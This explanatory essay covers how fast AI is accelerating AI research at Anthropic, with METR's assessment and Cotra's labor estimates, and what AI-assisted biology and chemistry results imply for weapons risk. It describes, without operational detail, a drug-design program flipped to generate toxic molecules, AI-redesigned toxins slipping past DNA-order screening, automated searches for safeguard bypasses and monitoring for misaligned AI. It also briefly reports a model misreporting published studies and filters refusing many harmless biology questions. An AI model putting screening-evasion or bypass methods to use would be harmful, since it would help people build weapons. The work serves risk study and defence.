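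For the second sign, the company needs a test that a model with the dangerous capability would be very unlikely to fail. For example, it might argue that a model can't speed up progress much if it can't do five out of ten research tasks by itself. If a model passed, the company would have to pause and investigate, though passing would not prove that the model is dangerous.

If the company sees either sign, it should pause development unless it already has strong protections. These include security that could keep a government from stealing the model, monitoring good enough to stop a misaligned AI from corrupting the training of its successors, and an outside body that must approve major decisions. Forethought also suggests that the company limit how fast it progresses, unless this would let a demonstrably less cautious competitor get ahead.

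The most useful detail is probably that AI need only be a *plausible* cause. A company can measure faster progress long before it can explain it, so a rule that required proof of the cause could easily take effect too late. The drawback is that a pause may turn out to be unnecessary if the real cause was new staff or a run of good ideas.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic updated its web page about the policy on December 2, but 3.4 was still the current version. A model, or the company's progress as a whole, can meet the threshold in two ways:

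1. Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
2. AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities overall to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to AI research, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing or general productivity, so that a continuation of the trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

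The July revision settled how the threshold applies when AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have slowed by half without AI's help, and AI keeps it at the old pace, then AI is doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic would still not consider the threshold met, because the trend might continue without accelerating. This fits the company's aim of catching a runaway process. It also means that AI could take over much of the research without meeting the threshold, as long as something else was slowing progress.

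Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of overall AI progress, while Forethought's early warning sign is a doubling of the rate of software progress alone. In the Anthropic policy's example, training compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup." A year at double that rate would bring an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). If compute still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years' worth (3 × 3 × 3). With these numbers, Anthropic's threshold is equivalent to the tripling of software progress that Forethought considered dangerous.

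Forethought's warning sign would come earlier. If software progress doubled, efficiency would rise ninefold in a year. Combined with three times the computing, that makes a 27-fold gain, or a year and a half of normal progress in one year. Under Forethought's warning sign, a company would therefore consider stopping when overall progress reached about 1.5 times its usual pace. The comparison is approximate because the baselines differ, but the gap matters when measurements fall between 1.5 and 2.

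### METR's investigation

Anthropic let METR examine its internal records from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. It took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

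METR had unusual access. It saw scores for unreleased models and the dates when most Anthropic employees had begun using them. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. News reports often shortened this to "twice as fast as a year ago". The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are clearly stated and have results that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. That range is the team's judgment, not a statistical confidence interval.

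The evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for METR's choice of which models to include. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

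When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and weaken the case for a doubling. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would leave the case mostly intact. Brinsa also mentions that Anthropic had a rather slow period before late 2025. Anthropic's policy calls for a comparison with the *fastest* earlier period, so progress at twice the average of a slow one would not be enough.

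METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

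METR had more evidence than this, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The company said it removed confidential details that might help rival developers speed up. This is a serious reason, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could spread the problem METR was investigating, but it is also convenient for a company with rivals and trade secrets. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said they left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

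The published evidence supports an acceleration, but outsiders have to trust METR to distinguish a doubling from, say, a factor of 1.5. One reason to trust METR is that the result surprised its own team. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Mowshowitz thinks they should have seen it coming, because people inside the companies had been saying so for months.

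Outsiders who looked only at released models could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone also fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace. That explanation fails once the unreleased models are included, and adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In October, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of the few outward signs of what Anthropic's internal models could do. It could not have shown how fast progress was, but it was a good reason to ask what else those models were being used for.

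METR's estimate is based on tasks with clear answers. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant but cautions that how well it applies to messier work is unclear.

### Had the July models crossed it already?

METR's second report that day covered an earlier point in time. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two.

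METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considers it plausible that they had crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. It calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

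These two conclusions are compatible, because the threshold measures the speed of progress, not how much harm the current models can do. METR also reported that most of the relevant researchers, both its own and Anthropic's, leaned toward thinking that the models had *not* crossed the threshold in July. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either number. A company that treats 1.97 as safe and 2 as a reason for new precautions is relying on precision it doesn't have.

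METR had criticized such a section before. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May, it concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered too small, too coarse and too badly framed to show much about the level of risk. METR also objected that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR judged that something like this had happened by October.

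### The share-offering documents

Anthropic announced in an unusual place, the prospectus for its public share offering, that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of the relevant paragraph.

On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On November 2, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had previously failed to spot such an acceleration until afterwards. On November 10, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic removed the statement about current models and wrote that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.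 Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, describes the model's tests and risks. In it, the company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Both statements can be true. Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, so it did not meet the threshold in the first way. The second way depends on the rate of progress across several models, and the policy lets Anthropic count expected progress as well as observed progress. So the company can expect its next few models to arrive at double the old rate without believing that the latest one has any particular ability.

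A good reason to count expected progress is that benchmark scores lag behind research. By the time several models have shown a faster trend, the research behind them is months old and the company is already using its results. Anthropic's admission that it missed an earlier acceleration is the best argument for not waiting. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the redacted material.

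The statement appears in a prospectus, which also affects how much weight it deserves. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, which encourages them to mention anything that might go wrong. Some investors may also see rapid progress as a reason to buy. Neither incentive makes the determination false, and METR had independently reached a similar estimate from Anthropic's data.

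### What Anthropic did next

The policy describes Anthropic's plans for this threshold. The company will fund ambitious research on defending itself against the best-equipped attackers. It will keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behavior by insiders, whether people or AIs. It will also systematically examine its models' behavior for signs of bad intentions, and get better at finding ways around its own safeguards.

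Anthropic completed one of these goals before the determination. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on October 6 the company finished an automated system for finding ways past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The goal was for the system to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. This precaution protects against misuse by customers but does little about the pace of research inside the company.

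Anthropic had mostly promised further plans on the pace of AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a policy framework on the subject, which the company had announced on October 19. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

The most visible step came on November 30, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei had already urged the whole industry to slow down in September, during METR's investigation.

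A pause in releases keeps new abilities away from criminals, but it doesn't by itself interrupt the feedback the threshold is about, because a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research. Forethought had recommended a pause in development. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had said that it would slow or pause only if its closest rivals verifiably did the same, since otherwise a rival would take the lead.

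The way Anthropic met the threshold could also weaken one of its precautions. The policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. If the company as a whole has met the threshold but no particular model has, it's unclear whether the requirement applies. Anthropic seems to have intended it to, since elsewhere the policy calls for outside review at the threshold without requiring that a particular model cross it.

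### From doubled progress to ten times the labor

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks a doubling implies something much more dramatic about the researchers. She explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold when the findings came out.

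She starts from the fact that overall progress has two sources, more training computing and better software. Progress here means the growth rate of effective computing, the product of the two. If overall progress doubles while computing grows no faster than before, software has to supply all of the increase:

software speedup = 2 + (old growth from computing / old growth from software)

If software and computing used to contribute equally, software progress must be three times as fast as before. If software used to contribute twice as much, its progress must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

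Next, researchers need computing as well as their own labor to improve software, because they have to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics in which output depends on several inputs multiplied together. With labor and experiments equally important, it is:

research output = √(labor × computing for experiments)

If computing for experiments stays on its old trend, doubling output takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times, which is why her range is 4 to 9.

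Cotra then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so after several months at the new pace, researchers need even more help to maintain it. Her guess for October 2026 is about tenfold, meaning that each researcher gets through ten days of thinking, reading, coding and everything else in a single day. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

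The answer depends heavily on the assumption that labor and experiments matter equally. The table below uses Cotra's formula to show how much labor would be needed under other assumptions, before any adjustment for harder ideas.

| Importance of labor | Labor needed to double research output | Labor needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 50% (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
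| 30% | 10 times | 39 times |

METR's uncertainty has an equally large effect. Suppose that computing and software used to contribute equally to progress, and that AI caused 80% of the speedup. If overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, AI alone raised it to 1.24 times the old rate. That requires software progress at 1.48 times its old rate, which takes 2.2 times the labor. With METR's central estimate of 2, the labor figure is 6.8, and with an estimate of 3, it is nearly 18. METR's range is therefore consistent with anything from a very good set of tools to a complete change in how the company works.

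Cotra finds some support in informal Slack polls, where Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, which is reasonable because the voters answered with emoji and people judge their own productivity badly. Cotra's calculation could have given anything from 2 to 18, so almost any poll result would have roughly matched it. Her conclusion that labor has sped up by more than overall progress is much safer than the figure of ten.

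Informed people had earlier disagreed widely about how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. After Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that this was very unlikely in Cotra's sense, where AI is worth as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast. According to the essay's full title, such a speedup would be a reason to expect advanced AI radically sooner. Cotra's calculation suggests that a speedup of about that size may have arrived by October.

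### Would bottlenecks stop it?

Cotra's larger worry is a feedback loop in which faster researchers could build better AI, which would make them faster still. A simple extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence within a year. The usual reply is that some other part of the work will become the bottleneck, as the rest of Gemini's training did when AlphaEvolve improved one routine.

Computing power for experiments is the obvious candidate for a bottleneck. An experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait weeks for a training run, as Brinsa notes, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping. Cotra's formula already accounts for some of this limit. It implies that another tenfold increase in labor would raise research output only about threefold (√10), and harder problems would offset part of that gain.

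But the formula also assumes that researchers can always make up for scarce computing with more thought. Suppose instead that a research cycle takes ten days, six of people working and four of waiting for computers, and that nothing can shorten the wait. Even if AI did the people's work instantly, the cycle would still take four days, so research could never be more than 2.5 times as fast. The feedback would eventually stop on its own, however capable the next model was.

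Real research is somewhere in between. A better researcher can save computing by running smaller experiments, predicting which ones will fail, or getting more out of each result. AI can also make computers more productive, as AlphaEvolve did. METR's estimate gives a rough limit on how rigid the bottleneck can be. If AI's part of the speedup required software progress at 2.6 times the old rate, as METR's central figures imply under the assumptions above, then fixed waiting was at most about 38% of the old cycle (1/2.6). Sceptics who think it was more than that should also doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration, which METR's uncertainty allows.

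According to Lorica, METR looked a year ahead and saw no obvious bottleneck that would keep research from accelerating further. This is probably the most important finding for deciding between the two views, but it is also one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. The finding also doesn't show that there are no bottlenecks, since one may not become apparent until the work that comes before it speeds up.

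Some of the necessary data may become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents involved, and how they divide their computing between uses. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company. If AI did a growing share of the research while the models improved no faster, that would be evidence of a bottleneck. If AI's share of the research and the pace of improvement rose together with no change in computing, the sceptics would have to explain what was still holding progress back.

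## Discoveries in biology and chemistry

A program that designs safe drugs has to identify poisons, at least roughly, in order to avoid them. A good result in chemistry is therefore more direct evidence of a dangerous ability than one in mathematics, where people can only guess whether the skill a model used to prove a theorem would also help it hack. Biology has similar overlaps. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it from components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

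A mathematical proof is finished once it is written down, but somebody has to make a molecule or a virus before it can cure or harm anyone. The need for laboratory work may therefore limit the danger from AI discoveries in biology and chemistry, much as scarce computing may limit the speed of AI research.

### A drug search in reverse

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to look for new medicines, described an exercise with a program that generated molecules and scored them, penalizing predicted toxicity. They changed it to reward predicted toxicity instead, and in under six hours it produced some 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for designing cancer drugs, recounts that the candidates included known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that the program predicted would be even more toxic.

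Nobody made or tested any of the 40,000 molecules, so their toxicity is only predicted. Searching for the highest scores also tends to select a program's mistakes, because a harmless molecule that it wrongly rates as deadly ends up near the top of the list. The known agents are better evidence than the new structures. They suggest that the search could find molecules that really are deadly, unless the program had learned them from its training data.

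According to the review, the hazard lies in how easily the team redirected the program and how many candidates it then produced. That hazard doesn't depend on whether any particular molecule would work. A program that is good at avoiding toxic molecules will almost always be good at finding them, so in this case the dangerous ability can be inferred from the useful one with near certainty. It is far less certain how much a list of candidates would help someone who wanted to hurt people, since deadly chemicals were already known and a new one would still exist only as a design.

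Urbina's team meant the paper as a warning and withheld the operational details. According to the review, people are still working out what the paper implies for governance. General-purpose models can now do some of the design work that used to need a specialized program. In one test of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the model a set of RNA sequences with scores from an unexplained experiment and asked it to design new sequences that would score well. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the best of them.

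Experts disagreed more about the model's help with chemical weapons. Two of the chemists who tested a version without the usual safeguards compared it to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it 0 out of 4, the score for help no better than a textbook or a simple web search.

### Viruses written by a language model

In September 2025, researchers from the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported complete AI-designed bacteriophages that worked in the laboratory. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria, and doctors sometimes use them against infections that antibiotics can't cure. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team used AI models to generate new genomes, with a well-studied virus called ΦX174 as the template. The models had learned the patterns in millions of genomes, much as a chatbot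 learns the patterns in text. The researchers used a computer to select the most promising genomes, then had these made and tested them on *E. coli*, the bacterium that ΦX174 infects.

King and colleagues obtained 16 working viruses. Some infected the bacteria as well as natural ΦX174 or better, according to Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages*. *AI-Designed Phages* explains that the result was surprising because AI was already good at designing single proteins, but even the simplest genome has several genes that have to work together, and one mutation is often enough to disable it. One of the new viruses packaged its DNA with a protein from a distant relative of ΦX174, so the models had done more than make small changes to the template.

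This is stronger evidence than the drug exercise because the designs worked in the laboratory, but it is also further from any harm to people. ΦX174 infects only bacteria and has a very small genome, and the new viruses infect the same host. The study therefore doesn't show that a model could design a virus for a different host, let alone for humans, or write the much longer genomes of many human viruses. The result also depended as much on a team of expert biologists as on their models, since the biologists chose the template, set the selection criteria and did the laboratory work.

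Changing a penalty into a reward would not reverse this search either. A phage is useful because it infects its target well, but the same property would be harmful in a virus with another target. How alarming the study is depends mostly on how hard it is to get from one target to the other, which the experiments did not test.

### Redesigned proteins and DNA orders

Most laboratories order DNA from manufacturers, many of which first check whether the order resembles a known dangerous sequence. AI tools for designing proteins have many good uses, but they can also produce a protein with a familiar shape and an unfamiliar sequence. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether someone could use such tools to redesign toxic proteins so that the screening software would miss them. Horvitz's answer was yes, according to Microsoft's *Researchers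 find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*.

In a test run on computers, the team used AI to rewrite proteins of concern while preserving their structure, then ran the results through the screening software. Microsoft compares this to paraphrasing, which can get a copied essay past a program that looks for matching sentences. Thousands of the variants passed undetected, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). Microsoft then worked with the software's makers to update it, and they distributed the improved version to DNA companies around the world. GlobalSpec reports that the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

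The updated software still missed 3% of the sequences. But nobody knows how the proteins would behave in reality, and a redesigned toxin may not be toxic. The missed sequences might therefore be harmless, as might many of the thousands that passed the original software.

Horvitz's team treated progress in protein design as a warning and looked for one specific harm that might follow, which let them test whether the worry was justified and act on it. The repair took time, though. *The Paraphrase Project*, a page on Horvitz's website, lists an internal report from October 2023, nearly two years before *Science* published the study. The design tools kept improving in the meantime. Better screening software also doesn't help if a company doesn't screen its orders. In *Anthropic report* (2026), the physician Céline Gounder counts DNA screening among the gaps in protection against biological weapons.

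### What novices could do with AI's help

Screening is only one obstacle between a design and a weapon. Somebody must also make the agent, confirm that it works and find a way to spread it. Suppose a project has four stages, including design, and a 30% chance of getting through each one, for an overall chance of 0.8% (0.3⁴). If AI made the design stage certain to succeed, the overall chance would more than triple, to 2.7%. That increase matters when success could mean a catastrophe, but the project would still probably fail. AI would be far more dangerous if it helped with all four stages.

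Laboratory work is hard to learn from text, so written tests may exaggerate how much a model helps. On a set of virology questions with images, experts average 22% and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) tested whether this kind of knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

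Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked without instruction, and the virus was harmless. The main measure was how many people completed a core set of three tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

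The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

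If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three tasks in a row, it would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. But in the trial, the researchers' estimate for the whole set was only 1.3, with a similarly wide range. One possible reason is that the tasks weren't independent, because someone careful enough to succeed at one was more likely to succeed at the others, with or without AI.

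The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It would have found no effect about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if AI had no effect, so the negative result reduces the odds that AI had such an effect by only about a third. It is better evidence against a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting.

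The trial is also weak evidence about experts. Hong and colleagues point out that a trained biologist can ask a model better questions and notice wrong answers, which the beginners often couldn't do. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show how to do the physical steps. An expert already knows those steps and may need the model for something else.

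Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Gounder, five of the cases involved scientists who used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked the scientists. The same research may have had an innocent purpose, and Anthropic says that skilled actors exploit this ambiguity to make dangerous work look ordinary. None of the five cases involved the company's strongest models.

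Finally, the participants used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are now far behind the best. Those models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Hong and colleagues say that newer models built for biology make fewer such errors, and warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A model that could watch a beginner work and correct mistakes might help much more, but finding out would require a new trial.

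### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets separate capability thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for known weapons, CB-1, applies to a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it to cause a catastrophe. The threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, applies to a model that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop one.

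The company treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1, which it calls a conservative choice because it is hard to be sure. It therefore takes precautions, including filtering conversations and protecting the models against theft. If Hong's result still held for current models, these precautions might be stricter than the evidence requires. But a company that waited for a trial to prove that a model gives significant help could easily have released it long before the results arrived.

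The disagreement is over CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company explains that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the CB-2 threshold. Mythos 5.1 rarely had ideas that experts considered new, and it tended to return to the same design however they prompted it. It gave overly optimistic plans until someone challenged them, and it sometimes misreported the findings of published studies.

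In November, Anthropic reached the same decision about Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise that gave teams 16 hours to solve a research problem with the model's help. Most participants said they couldn't have done it in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its suggestions were.

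Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects to the method, which is to gather many scores and then make a judgment, without saying beforehand what scores would have led to a different one. Each model is a little better than the last, and Mowshowitz doubts this approach would catch a sudden jump in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* raises a related problem. Anthropic's conclusion about that model depended heavily on exercises with human participants, and the newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May.

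Anthropic also changed the threshold during 2026. CB-2 used to cover a model that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out any other way it might help. In June, Anthropic had written that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that the decision about CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models. That description is hard to reconcile with the old wording, unless the help was only with known weapons. The new wording is more precise, but it makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic made the change when its models were getting close to the old one.

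### When useful research counts as evidence

Neither threshold's definition lists a beneficial discovery as enough to cross it, but Anthropic already uses success at beneficial tasks as evidence when assessing CB-2. It describes the RNA design test as an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient", much like the test of research tasks that Forethought proposed. In another test, a model predicts which modified versions of a harmless virus, of a kind used in gene therapy, will assemble correctly. Mythos 5.1 passed both tests.

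A third exercise comes closer to the wording of the threshold. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in the use of AI models, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. The specialists' plans scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organizers that the model had largely made up for the missing expertise. It still decided that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, because the specialists had noticed technical problems that the model missed. The exercise had very few teams and produced only written plans, but it would be hard to design a beneficial task that tests more directly whether a model can replace a specialist.

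An original discovery in biology would be much stronger evidence of dangerous capability than a drug candidate found by testing thousands of variations on a known molecule. Anthropic's case that its models are below CB-2 depends partly on their lack of new ideas. If one of them made a discovery unassisted that specialists considered truly new, that part of the case would fail. Anthropic also admits that its time-limited tests may miss general improvements that make biological research more productive. A record of what scientists have achieved with the model over several months could help fill that gap.

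Beneficial discoveries are weaker evidence about CB-1. The knowledge behind a known weapon already exists, so a model doesn't need to be original to help a beginner with it. The model does need to explain practical work to someone who can't tell when the explanation is wrong, and experts' success with the model doesn't show that it can do this.

Anthropic restricted biology research on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 more tightly than on earlier models, even though it judged both to be below the CB-2 threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that companies now make many decisions in the gray area below such thresholds and should define warning levels for it, based on which obstacles a model has removed. Success at a beneficial task could show that a model has removed an obstacle. The crop exercise, for example, showed that part of the need for specialists had gone.

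### Older rules for risky research

Biologists had to decide what to do about useful but dangerous results long before AI produced any. In 2001, Australian researchers working on a contraceptive vaccine to control mice reported that they had accidentally made a much deadlier mousepox virus. Governments call such work dual-use research of concern, meaning research with a legitimate purpose whose results someone could directly misuse to do serious harm.

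A 2012 American policy required a review of research that involved any of 15 listed germs and toxins and could reasonably be expected to have one of seven kinds of effect, such as making a germ more harmful or easier to spread. Reviewers weighed the benefits against the risks and could ask for changes to the experiments or the planned publications. From 2015, research institutions had to set up their own committees to do these reviews.

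The policy came too late to apply to the case that made it famous. By 2011, two teams studying how a pandemic might start had produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. When a government advisory board examined the work, the experiments were over and the papers were ready for publication. The board first asked the journals to leave out important details. A few months later it reversed its advice, and both papers appeared in full.

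It is hard to know how much harm the rules have prevented, but they have probably missed a good deal of risky research. A stricter process introduced in 2017 for potential pandemic germs examined only a handful of projects in its first five years, and in 2023 the advisory board called its definitions too narrow. The government wrote a broader policy, but President Trump ordered a replacement the day before it was due to take effect in May 2025. In September 2026, Gounder was still asking why the government hadn't restricted the most dangerous experiments.

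The 2012 policy's reliance on a list of agents is a particular weakness for AI research. ΦX174 was not among the 15 agents, and Urbina's exercise involved chemicals on a computer, so neither would have triggered a review. The condition about expected effects is more useful because it covers what the research might make possible, before anyone knows the result. It would have fit Urbina's exercise well, since the team was deliberately looking for toxic molecules.

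AI companies now make similar decisions about individual conversations. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test with 542 biology questions in three tiers. SecureBio thinks models should refuse the most dangerous questions, answer the ordinary ones for everybody, and answer a middle tier, named after dual-use research of concern, only for verified researchers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a comparable arrangement, in which biomedical organizations can apply to use Mythos 5.2 with fewer safeguards than the public version has.

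A committee can spend weeks on one project and question the people who proposed it, whereas a filter must work within seconds from the conversation alone, so it is likely to refuse many harmless requests. In SecureBio's tests, one Anthropic model answered about 37% of the harmless questions in October and 57% in early November.

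## How publicity hides or exaggerates the risk

Most people hear about a breakthrough from the company that made it, or from journalists who start with the company's announcement. These announcements describe the benefits at length. Psychologists have found that reading about a technology's benefits can lower people's estimates of its risks, even when the text doesn't mention risk.

### Why good news seems safe

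People often judge both the risks and the benefits of something from how good or bad it makes them feel. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, named this shortcut the affect heuristic and tested it on 213 students at the University of Oregon. The students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Depending on the student's group, the texts described high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. For example, the high-benefit text on nuclear power explained that nuclear power doesn't depend on imported oil but didn't mention accidents or waste, so a careful reader had no reason to change the risk rating.

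On average, students' ratings of risk and benefit moved in opposite directions. After they read that nuclear power has low risks, their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02. But many individuals didn't follow this pattern. The texts shifted the rating they were aimed at in only half the cases, and in those cases the other rating moved in the opposite direction, as predicted, 45% of the time and in the same direction 23% of the time. In a smaller experiment with 54 Australian students, the tendency to see beneficial things as safe was stronger when the students had only about five seconds per rating, roughly as long as many people spend on a headline.

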